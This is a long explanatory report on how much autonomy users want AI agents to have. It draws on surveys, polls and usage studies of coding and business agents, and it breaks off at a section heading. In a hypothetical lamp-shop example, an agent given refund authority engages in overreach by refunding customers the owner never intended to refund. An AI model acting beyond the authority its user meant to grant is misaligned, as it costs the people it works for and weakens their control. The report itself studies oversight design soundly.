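# How much autonomy users want AI agents to have: what people say, what they do, and how to weigh customer feedback

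## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority to act, and how can demand for it be measured?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending a message, changing a file or making a payment, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. Software engineers were the first to use agents at scale, and companies now offer them to office workers and shoppers as well. Anyone who sells an agent has to decide how much it may do before a person checks its work. Requiring approval for every action takes up the customer's time, but an agent that never asks may send money to the wrong account. Customers' preferences are an obvious guide to setting that limit, but they are hard to establish, partly because people use words like "autonomy" and "predictable" to mean several different things.

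Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how its customers use agents, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also requires the language model to run the workflow, choosing the next step and recognizing when the job is finished, so a simple chatbot that uses a language model does not qualify.

Suppose a firm of four people sells lamps online and gets a few dozen refund requests a week. At first its agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order and proposes a sum, and an employee checks the proposal and makes the payment herself. Later the firm connects the agent to the payment system, but before each refund the agent must show a permission prompt, which is a request to approve a single action. Osmani (2026), writing for software engineers in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, calls this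 kind of supervised action the default for most people. Finally the owner switches on auto-approve, and the agent pays refunds without prompts.

Connecting the payment system gives the agent a new tool. Switching on auto-approve gives it operational authority, meaning permission to take actions with real effects without a person approving each one. The model can stay the same through both changes. The owner could also grant only partial authority, letting refunds under $50 go through and keeping the approval prompt for the rest. The OpenAI guide recommends a similar approach. It suggests rating each tool by whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible and how much money is at stake, and having a person oversee large refunds until there is more confidence in the agent.

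Authority in this sense is narrower than delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as transferring responsibility and accountability along with authority. That definition doesn't suit the lamp firm well, since a customer who gets the wrong refund will complain to the owner whatever the settings were. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the authority a user hands over from whether the agent then uses it as the user expected. An owner who meant the agent to refund broken lamps may find that it has also been refunding people who disliked the color. This is usually called overreach, because the payment system allowed those refunds but she never asked for them.

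### Five roles for the user

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice from a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work to the levels used for self-driving cars. For agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to run without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the role left to the user.

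1. Operator. The user plans and drives the work, and the agent acts only when called on. An employee opens a refund case and asks for a draft.
2. Collaborator. Both plan and both do tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. The agent drafts the routine replies while the employee writes to the angry customers.
3. Consultant. The agent leads, and comes to the user for preferences and knowledge. It asks the owner how generous she wants to be about late parcels, then works through the queue on that basis.
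4. Approver. The agent comes to the user only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature for something consequential. It settles every claim and holds the refunds above $50 for a yes or no.
5. Observer. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Whether the user is a consultant or an approver, the agent stops and asks for her input. It asks a consultant an open question about what she wants, but gives an approver a finished answer to confirm. Confirming takes much less thought, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the concern that approvers will approve answers without properly checking them.

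After the lamp seller turns on auto-approve, the agent still comes back to her when a payment fails or an order number is missing, and she can still interrupt it and tell it to stop refunding shipping costs. An observer in Feng and colleagues' sense has no such means of involvement, so she has not become one. Switching off approvals therefore does not make an agent fully autonomous, and most of the evidence on how people use agents is about whether they have switched off approvals.

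Feng and colleagues mainly argue that a developer can set an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. They describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), would behave at all five levels of autonomy if only the user's involvement changed. A strong agent can consult its user before every step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is roughly the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it may still be highly autonomous if it runs calculations for hours without supervision.

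Not everyone separates autonomy from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues on which higher levels of autonomy arrive as capability grows. Capability does at least limit which settings are sensible, since it would be foolish to let the refund agent pay alone if it misread one order in five. Feng and colleagues' proposal for measuring an agent's level also fits poorly with their own definition, because it grades the agent on what it can do unaided, which is close to measuring capability. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate on all of them, it counts as level five. If it falls short, the testers add more user help each round until it passes. This supports a more modest claim, that a better model widens the range of reasonable settings but somebody still has to choose one.

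A single ladder also combines several choices into one. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about agents in everyday scenarios and came to treat delegation as a mix of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. An agent that prepares every refund but waits for a person to approve it does almost all of the execution and has none of the authority. The researchers use the term "bounded autonomy" for the broader pattern in which the agent does much of the work and a person stays involved or keeps the final say.

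### Three meanings of "predictable"

Users often ask for an agent to be predictable, and the lamp seller could mean any of three things by it.

She may mean that the same input gives the same result, so that two customers with the same cracked shade get the same answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running each task five times and scoring it (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that wrongly refuses the customer with the cracked shade on every run therefore scores perfectly, so consistency alone does little for the customer. Scores were modest across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including the newest.

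Or she may mean that the agent stays within known limits. It might offer $10 for a scratched base on Monday and $15 on Tuesday, which fails the first test, but never pay more than $50 or pay anyone except the buyer. OpenAI asks for roughly this combination in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The company wants an agent to fill in details by itself while carefully controlling its side effects in the world. Rabanser and colleagues count the share of tasks in which an agent breaks none of the rules set for it. Wrong charges and wrong refunds were the most common violation for every model in a simulated customer-service test, although the most recent models broke the rules much less often.

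The remaining meaning is that the user knows when the agent will stop and ask. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" for a related property, whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. This has two parts, calibration and discrimination. If the refund agent reports 90% confidence in every refund and gets 90% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but the owner can't tell which tenth to check. For that she needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on the refunds that turn out right than on those that turn out wrong. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service test, but not noticeably on a test of general assistant tasks.

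The owner also wants to be able to predict when the agent will pause. Even if it pauses at exactly the right moments, she will keep checking her phone if she can't tell beforehand when those will be. A simple rule that the agent always asks about amounts above $50 is easier to predict and doesn't require a clever model.

### What people say and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preference, which is what a person says they want, from revealed preference, which is what their choices suggest they want given the available options, defaults and costs. The lamp seller might say in a survey that she would never let software pay out her money. On a Friday evening with sixty claims waiting, she might also tick the box that stops the approval prompts. Neither fully shows what she wants. She might want something different on reflection, say after going through a month of the agent's refunds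 with her accountant, and no survey or log measures that directly.

Seven kinds of evidence come up again and again in arguments about how much autonomy users want.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | What people say they would allow, including people who have never used an agent | What they would do with a real task in front of them |
| Written requests | What users cared about enough to put in their own words | What users who never write in would want |
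| Settings | What a user currently lets the agent do unasked | Whether the user chose the setting or just left it alone |
| Approvals | That the user let an action through | Whether the user read the request |
| Interruptions | That the user stepped in while the agent was working | Whether the user wanted less autonomy or had something to add |
| Purchases | That people will pay for the product at its price | Whether they paid for the autonomy or for something else in it |
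| Continued use | That the product is worth coming back to | Whether users like its level of autonomy or put up with it |

Survey answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely. Someone deciding whether to use a real agent can't assume it is that competent. Shao and colleagues also asked how much collaboration between worker and AI the task would need to go well, and treated the answers as the level of human involvement that workers want. But an employee may think the agent could answer customers perfectly well without her and still want to do it herself. Some surveys also leave out the time lost when an agent asks for permission. The survey behind the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts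 For You (Or As You)* included it by asking about agents that seek permission even when this makes them slower, though respondents didn't actually have to wait.

Records of behavior are also hard to interpret, partly because they reflect default settings as well as users' choices. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require manual approval of each action unless the user changed the setting, so running without prompts took some effort. Anthropic then switched new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans to a mode in which an automated check replaces the prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). From August 2026, a count of sessions without prompts therefore also includes people who never opened the settings.

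Interruptions are also hard to interpret, because few of them are complaints about too much autonomy. Anthropic found that people most often interrupt Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections. Others interrupt because they think the agent is slow, or because they have enough help to continue on their own.

Not using a tool is even weaker evidence of what people want. Shao and colleagues compared their survey with logs from Anthropic's chatbot and found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of its usage. They suspect that early adopters dominate the logs. The occupations might also be small, or employers might not have allowed the chatbot. Almost any of these explanations is more plausible than the idea that the workers did not want the automation they had asked for.

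*Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that half of the 1,442 Australian adults in an October 2026 survey by the research firm Conjointly would not let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking with them first. Anthropic found that, before the default in Claude Code changed, newer users ran the agent with no approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. These are different people with different tasks, so both findings can be right. But the Claude Code figures would have been hard to guess from the survey, and neither source shows whether the Australians would want fewer checks after 750 sessions of their own.

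## What do people say they want agents to do without asking?

People who already use AI mostly say they want an agent to do much of a job but leave them some say in it. In polls of the general public, many more people reject agents outright, partly because these polls include people who want nothing to do with AI. Both proportions also depend a good deal on how the pollster words the question.

### Workers on their own jobs

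Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in an unusually wide range of jobs. The workers rated 844 computer-based tasks across 104 occupations. For credit analysts, one such task was judging the risk of a loan. The researchers recruited the workers through LinkedIn and two websites for paid online work, Prolific and Upwork. Each worker rated only tasks from their own occupation that they said they knew. Before rating the tasks, workers gave a short spoken interview about their work and considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether automating it might threaten their job.

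The researchers devised the Human Agency Scale to describe how involved a person stays. Unlike on most automation scales, a higher number means more human involvement.

- H1. The agent does the whole task alone.
- H2. The agent needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3. The person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4. The agent can't complete the task successfully without human input.
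- H5. The agent can't function at all unless a person stays involved throughout.

H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, or 45%. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5. H3 was the middle of the five options workers saw, and it was worded as needing "moderate" collaboration. Some workers who chose it probably did want a partner, but others may have picked the middle because they weren't sure.

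Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI researchers and practitioners rate how much human involvement the same tasks needed, given what agents could do at the time. Workers wanted more involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on about a quarter. So workers leaned toward keeping more control than the technology required, but not on a majority of tasks. The expert ratings are also an uncertain benchmark, because the experts agreed with one another only moderately (0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

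The experts thought that agents could already do most of the work alone in 16 occupations, including computer programming, proofreading and travel booking. These 16 include five of the ten occupations where workers and experts differed most. They are also the jobs where a company would be most tempted to sell hands-off automation, in which an agent finishes the task and shows the user only the result.

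The same workers welcomed quite a lot of automation. When asked how much they would want an AI system to do a task if it could do all of it, they gave an average answer above the midpoint for 46% of tasks. The most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work, which appeared in 69% of the responses that were at least moderately favorable. Only about 7% of tasks averaged "a lot" or more and about 6% averaged "slightly" or less, although an average near the middle can hide a split between workers who strongly want automation and workers who strongly oppose it. Workers in the arts, design and media were much less keen, with only 17% of their tasks above the midpoint. In the interviews, some of them wanted AI to make their workflow less tedious or to help with research, but not to do the creative work.

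All these answers date from January to May 2025, before the current generation of agents. The experts' ratings are surely out of date, because agents can now do much more. Workers' wishes may have changed too, since many had little idea in early 2025 of what an agent could do. The data also showed a modest but clear tendency for workers to hold on to tasks they enjoy, and that is less likely to have changed.

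### Everyday life

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults a similar question between April and July 2026, and extended it beyond paid work. They wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, such as booking travel, adjusting the heating and coping with emotional distress. Each respondent rated one scenario from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. All the respondents had used AI, and more than half used a chatbot or similar tool at least daily.

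The researchers asked respondents how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The answers were "none" (16%), "a little" (18%), "a moderate amount" (26%), "a lot" (26%) and "the entire amount" (15%). About seven in ten answers were therefore in favor of the AI doing part of the task, but not all of it.

The areas of life differed considerably, and so did the sums that people said they would pay for an automated version of the task.

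| Area of life | Average automation wanted (0 = none, 4 = all) | Median one-time price |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10 |
| Work | 1.96 | $15 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5 |

People disagreed about personal finance more than its unremarkable average in the table suggests. Compared with the survey as a whole, more respondents wanted the AI to do everything (17%) and more wanted it to do nothing (19%). A bank that designed for the average customer would suit neither group. People were less divided about mental health, where 32% wanted no AI at all and 10% wanted it to do everything.

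Wheeler and colleagues then tested which factors were associated with wanting more automation, using a statistical model that held the other answers, the area of life and the respondent's background constant. Trust in the agent stood out, with each extra point on a five-point scale associated with wanting almost half a point more automation. People who had already used AI for the task wanted 0.16 points more than those who hadn't. Each extra point of expected savings was associated with wanting 0.07 points more, and each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling with wanting 0.08 points less. These results don't establish cause, since someone who wants to hand off a chore might come to trust the agent for that reason.

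Concern about privacy made no detectable difference, even though respondents worried about it a good deal, most of all in mental health and personal finance. The most likely explanation is that the model already includes trust. Someone who fears that an agent will leak her bank details will presumably trust it less, so the effect of her worry is counted under trust. The null result therefore means that privacy worries add little to a prediction that already takes trust into account.

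Respondents named low prices, with a median of $10 once or $5 a month, and about three in ten answers were zero. These prices were hypothetical, and one answer was $200,000. People who wanted more automation were more likely to name a price above zero, but the prices they named were no higher than those of others who would pay something. The differences between areas of life also suggest that enthusiasm for automation is a poor predictor of sales. Respondents wanted the most automation in travel, where the median price was $5, but would pay the most at work, where they wanted rather less of it.

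The ratings don't show which parts of a task people would hand over. Someone who wants an agent to do "a lot" of her travel booking might want it to find the flights and let her pay, or to pay and let her choose the hotel. Respondents who wanted at least a little automation could explain in their own words how the AI should do it, and 2,156 of their answers were clear enough to classify. Two-thirds asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself, and 26% asked for both. One person wanted the agent to find a suitable appointment time and then ask before confirming it.

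Wheeler and colleagues read these answers as a preference for bounded autonomy. That is reasonable, but only 8.8% of the answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did. The other respondents may have taken a final check for granted or not thought about it. The researchers didn't ask them directly, and people who wanted no AI at all never saw the question.

### Software developers

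A survey of software developers gives more direct evidence about approval. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft for *You Shall Not Pass!* and sorted their answers into five levels of AI autonomy. At level 1, the AI has no part in the task. At level 2, it makes suggestions and the developer does the work. At level 3, the AI may do the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer approves it. At level 4, it goes ahead unless the developer steps in, and at level 5, it decides and acts with hardly any human involvement.

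The developers described in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle, rather than choosing from this scale. Three language models then classified each of 1,535 answers about particular tasks by the highest level of autonomy the developer would tolerate, and the majority decided the level. Two researchers independently classified a sample of the answers and agreed closely with the models.

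The median answer was level 3. Of all answers, 74% were at level 3 or below, 10% were at level 4 and 16% were at level 5, so developers would let AI proceed without required approval on about a quarter of tasks. These shares are approximate, because a developer who writes that AI should generate the tests but doesn't mention approval may or may not expect to review them. The researchers assigned answers that fell between two levels, about 8% of the total, to the lower one, so the true share at levels 4 and 5 could be a few points higher.

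Developers accepted the most autonomy in testing, code review and security work, where checking is already part of the job. The median was only level 2 for design and planning, and for a mixed group of activities that included mentoring, learning and communicating with clients. Some developers wanted no AI in mentoring at all because they saw the relationship as its purpose. Developers also kept more control over work they identified with and enjoyed. This resembles the fear of lost fulfillment among Wheeler and colleagues' respondents, although those respondents came from a different population and answered a different question.

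Developers with more experience using AI tools tended to accept more autonomy, as did those with a higher tolerance for risk, but years spent in software made no clear difference. Together, the kind of task and everything else the researchers measured accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the answers. When their model also allowed for each developer's personal leaning toward more or less autonomy, it accounted for 49%. Two developers with similar experience and similar work may therefore want quite different amounts of autonomy from the same agent.

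This is also a selective sample. The researchers emailed 8,000 Microsoft developers and received 1,193 responses. Removing incomplete and careless responses and people with no AI experience left 860, and the researchers then excluded another 412 people who had written nothing of substance. The survey is probably older than the paper. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), by members of the same team, describes a July 2025 survey of 860 Microsoft developers. If it is the same survey, these developers were describing limits they would set on future AI while using the tools of mid-2025.

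### What the public tells pollsters

Polls of the general public reach people whom these three surveys largely miss. One is the Conjointly survey of Australians that Laguilles describes, and several others cover Britain. YouGov polled 1,187 British adults in December 2025 about AI that takes actions. The consulting firm EY surveyed 1,000 consumers for *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026). The research company Censuswide questioned 2,000 adults about agents, and its figures appear in a Ukrainian news item, InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* ("84% of Britons aren't ready to hand AI agents significant control", 2026). The largest British survey is in *AI Consumer Research* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, for which the research firm Yonder questioned 5,026 people with bank accounts in April 2026.

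| Source and sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Laguilles, 1,442 Australian adults | Would you consider using a personal AI agent? | 26% yes, 51% no, 23% unsure |
| The same Australians | Which of ten tasks would you let it do without checking first? | 50% none of them; 25% adding to a shopping list; 17% managing a calendar |
| InternetUA, 2,000 British adults | How much control would you give an agent? | 34% none; 27% prepare actions and wait for approval; 23% do routine tasks and ask about important ones |
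| YouGov, 1,187 British adults | What would you never trust AI to do? | 72% act for them without approval for each action |
| EY, 1,000 British consumers | Would you be comfortable relying on fully autonomous, agent-led systems? | 14% yes |
| FCA, 5,026 British bank customers | Would you use this AI financial service? | 36% if it recommends; 30% if it acts with permission each time; 20% if it acts alone within rules they set |
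| Wheeler and colleagues, 289 American AI users | How much of this task would you want AI to do? | 16% none, 69% part of it, 15% all |

A newspaper could accurately report from this table either that 72% of Britons reject unsupervised agents or that half of Britons would give an agent something to do, because the questions differ so much.

YouGov asked which things people would never trust AI to do under any circumstances. One option was acting on their behalf without approval for each action, which covers everything from adding milk to a shopping list to emptying a bank account. Someone who would allow the first could reasonably tick the box because of the second. Censuswide's poll, which came out ten months later, offered choices in between, and 23% of its respondents were willing to let an agent handle routine tasks by itself. The two firms asked such different questions that the gap between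 their results doesn't show that Britons had warmed to agents.

The 84% in InternetUA's title combines the 34% who would give an agent no control, the 27% who want it to prepare actions and wait, and the 23% who would let it do routine work. The last two groups, 50% in total, describe bounded autonomy.

People tend to be more willing to let an agent act when asked about a specific task than when asked about agents in general. In Australia, only 26% would consider using a personal agent, yet as many as half would let one do at least one of ten listed tasks unchecked. Some people who declined or hesitated to use an agent at all must therefore have still allowed one to do something. EY found a similar gap. Only 14% of its British respondents were comfortable relying on fully autonomous systems, but 34% of people in its global results would prefer an AI assistant to contact customer service and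 fix a problem without their intervention (EY, 2026). These percentages come from different populations, so the gap isn't due only to wording.

The stakes of a task matter at least as much as how specific it is. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) reports a poll by the research firm Attest in which few of those same adults would let an AI assistant move their savings or trade investments. Willingness drops similarly for purchases. In Accenture's *Consumer Pulse 2026* (2026), a survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, 74% would let an agent handle routine tasks, 32% would hand over purchase decisions and 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping.

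### Separating dislike of autonomy from dislike of AI

Most of these polls can't distinguish people who object to an agent acting alone from people who object to AI in general. The FCA survey comes closest, because each respondent judged three versions of the same service. Each saw one of five services, such as managing insurance or moving money between accounts. In the first version, the AI only made recommendations. In the second, it could also act, but had to ask permission every time. In the third, it acted by itself under rules the customer had set in advance, and notified the customer afterward.

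The share who would probably or definitely use the service fell from 36% to 30% to 20% across the three versions. But 52% of respondents said they wouldn't use even the first version, in which the AI only gives advice, and 68% said they wouldn't use the third. Most of the opposition to the autonomous version therefore already existed when the AI could only give advice, so a company that added more approval steps would win over few of these people.

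Moving money between accounts was the least popular service at every level of autonomy. Support fell from 24% when the AI only made recommendations to 16% when it acted alone, a smaller drop than for insurance, which fell from 46% to 24%. Respondents always saw the three versions in order of increasing autonomy, which may have exaggerated the differences because they could guess that the last was meant to be the most alarming. Showing each person only one version would have avoided this.

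In the third version, the customer decides in advance what the AI may do, so it also isn't full automation in the sense of an agent left to its own judgment. Both this version and the one that asks permission each time are forms of bounded autonomy. Among Censuswide's respondents, too, some wanted the agent to wait for approval and slightly fewer would let it handle routine matters alone. A product manager who hears that customers want to "stay in control" still has to find out which form they mean, because asking permission each time requires a prompt for every action, while setting limits in advance requires hardly any.

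Still, many members of the public don't want agents to have even bounded autonomy. In Censuswide's poll, the 34% who would give an agent no control were the largest single group, though the two middle groups together outnumbered them. Older people were much more reluctant. Among Britons aged 55 and over, 47% would give an agent no control, and in Australia 12% of people over 55 would consider using one, compared with 38% of those under 30. Americans were somewhat more open than Australians. When Conjointly asked 1,385 Americans the same questions, 40% were unwilling to let an agent do any of the ten tasks unchecked, compared with 50% of Australians.

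The studies by Wheeler and colleagues and by Choudhuri and colleagues included only people who had used AI, which helps explain why they found fewer refusals. In the FCA survey, people who had used AI were more willing to use every version of the service. Using AI may make people more comfortable with it, or people who are already comfortable with it may be more likely to use it. Even among those who had used AI, willingness fell from 48% for recommendations to 40% for acting with permission and 28% for acting alone.

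## How much autonomy do people grant the agents they already use?

People who use coding agents a lot tend to stop approving individual actions, but they keep watching and correcting the agent. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see what its customers do as well as what they say. Almost all of this evidence concerns software, so it is a poor guide to how office workers or shoppers will behave.

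Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sets of records. One covers sessions in Claude Code, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish because the product is its own. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. Anthropic can't reliably link these calls into sessions, so it judged each one separately, using the instructions and conversation around it. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't read customers' conversations, so Claude labeled them and the researchers checked its labels against internal data where they could.

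### From approving to watching

Newer users used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

Anthropic concludes from these trends that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Suppose the agent is about to rewrite the wrong file. A developer who gets a permission prompt can refuse it, but one who has switched the prompts off has to notice the mistake and stop the agent, which counts as an interruption. An interruption therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the user wants less autonomy.

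That is the most natural reading, but the averages don't prove it, because the experienced users who auto-approve may not be the same people as those who interrupt. Comparing interruption rates with and without prompts among equally experienced users would help. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. The most experienced group is also unusual. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study must have averaged about five a day.

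*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a later and independent study from Stanford, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to log their work publicly. About 69% of the sessions came from Claude Code. Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, which is closer to the rate for beginners in Anthropic's data than to the rate for experienced users. But counting interruptions misses most of the supervision, because after roughly 46% of turns these developers corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported that it had failed. They did so about equally often in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code they kept.

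Developers describe their own habits similarly. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About 69% of those who answered the questions on oversight said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52% said they check the result once it has finished. Some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept certain tools, passwords or sensitive code off-limits.

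Users also make most of the decisions about what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. This is close to what people described when they told Wheeler and colleagues that they wanted an agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved.

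Claude took about 10 actions per user message on average. In typical sessions, it took about 5 for novices and 12 for experts. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code. Much of this gap comes from differences in the work. When Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks, months, occupations and models, each step up its five-level expertise scale went with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from the lowest level to the highest.

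### When the agent stops by itself

Users limit an agent's autonomy by interrupting it, and Claude Code also limits its own by stopping to ask or report. In Anthropic's February study, Claude sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for the stops in 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
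| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct it or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
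| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval. Far more often, Claude asked what the user wanted, which makes the user a consultant rather than an approver in Feng and colleagues' terms. The listed reasons cover only 68% of interruptions, so some of the rest may have been complaints about overreach.

Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Claude also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain, but concedes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

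Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in their Claude Code sessions, where the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The developers they studied were early adopters working on public code, and the records run several months later, when Claude may have behaved differently. The researchers may also have counted fewer kinds of stops as questions. So it isn't safe to assume that an agent without permission prompts will usually ask when it should.

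### How long agents run, and whether they could do more

The median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's study lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew much. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Baumann and colleagues later found a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes.

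Anthropic thinks models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang." It argues that better models can't be the only reason for longer runs, because run lengths rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The company also cites an estimate by METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

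The comparison with METR is weak, and Anthropic warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable. METR's five hours is the time a person would need for the task. If an agent can do that task in 20 minutes, a 42-minute run may cover more than five hours of human work. METR's figure also requires the agent to succeed only half the time, which is a low standard for delegation. The lamp seller would be foolish to let an agent rebuild her website unattended if it had a 50% chance of failing.

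OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates how long each task would take a person, which allows a fairer comparison. By May 2026, 70.2% of a sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had made at least one request that a model judged would take a person over an hour, and 25.6% had made one judged to take more than eight hours. Because one request was enough to count, these figures show only that people hand over long tasks at least occasionally. They don't measure how often the agent succeeded or how often the user had to step in.

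The other evidence for an overhang is also open to doubt. Run lengths depend on who uses the product as well as how much they trust it. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic thinks this may be one reason the longest runs got shorter. The internal figures might even count against an overhang. If staff intervened less because the model got better, the autonomy they granted was keeping up with its abilities.

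An overhang is still plausible, because people take time to learn what a new tool can do. But it would mean only that agents could do more alone, and users may not want them to. Many runs are short because the request was small. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the most common specific kind of request was for help understanding existing code.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply outside software. Anthropic studied only its own models, and the findings about experience come only from a coding product. A developer can run code to see whether it works and can usually undo a bad change, but checking a contract or a diagnosis may take as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic expects that people in such fields may be slower to move from approving each action to watching the agent work.

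Watching agents also gets harder when several run at once, although most people don't yet have this problem. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined a week of Codex use in June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at the same time. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% kept to one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. On one day that month, the median OpenAI employee's agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which nobody could follow step by step. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of the product and know it well, so most workplaces may never use agents this heavily.

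### Agents that companies build

Anthropic's sample of tool calls extends beyond Claude Code, though nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

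The true share with a person involved is probably below 73%. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's labels, the "no human involvement" labels were nearly always right, but some of the "human involvement" labels were wrong. For example, a customer's message might appear in a call only because the agent was moderating it. The figure could also miss some human involvement, since a company may review an agent's work later, outside Anthropic's view.

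Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One reason for the difference is that approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them. The difference doesn't show that people are less careful when more is at stake, because complex tasks aren't necessarily riskier than simple ones.

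Claude also rated groups of similar calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Showing patients' medical records to people who asked for them scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 and 7.6. That fits the survey finding that people are more cautious when the stakes are higher. But trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, though many people with money in the account would rate the risk higher. Some of these trades may have been simulations, which Anthropic couldn't distinguish from real ones.

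These figures mostly reflect decisions by the businesses that build agents. A shopper who talks to a store's refund agent usually can't choose whether an employee checks the agent's decisions.

### Permissions that users leave in place

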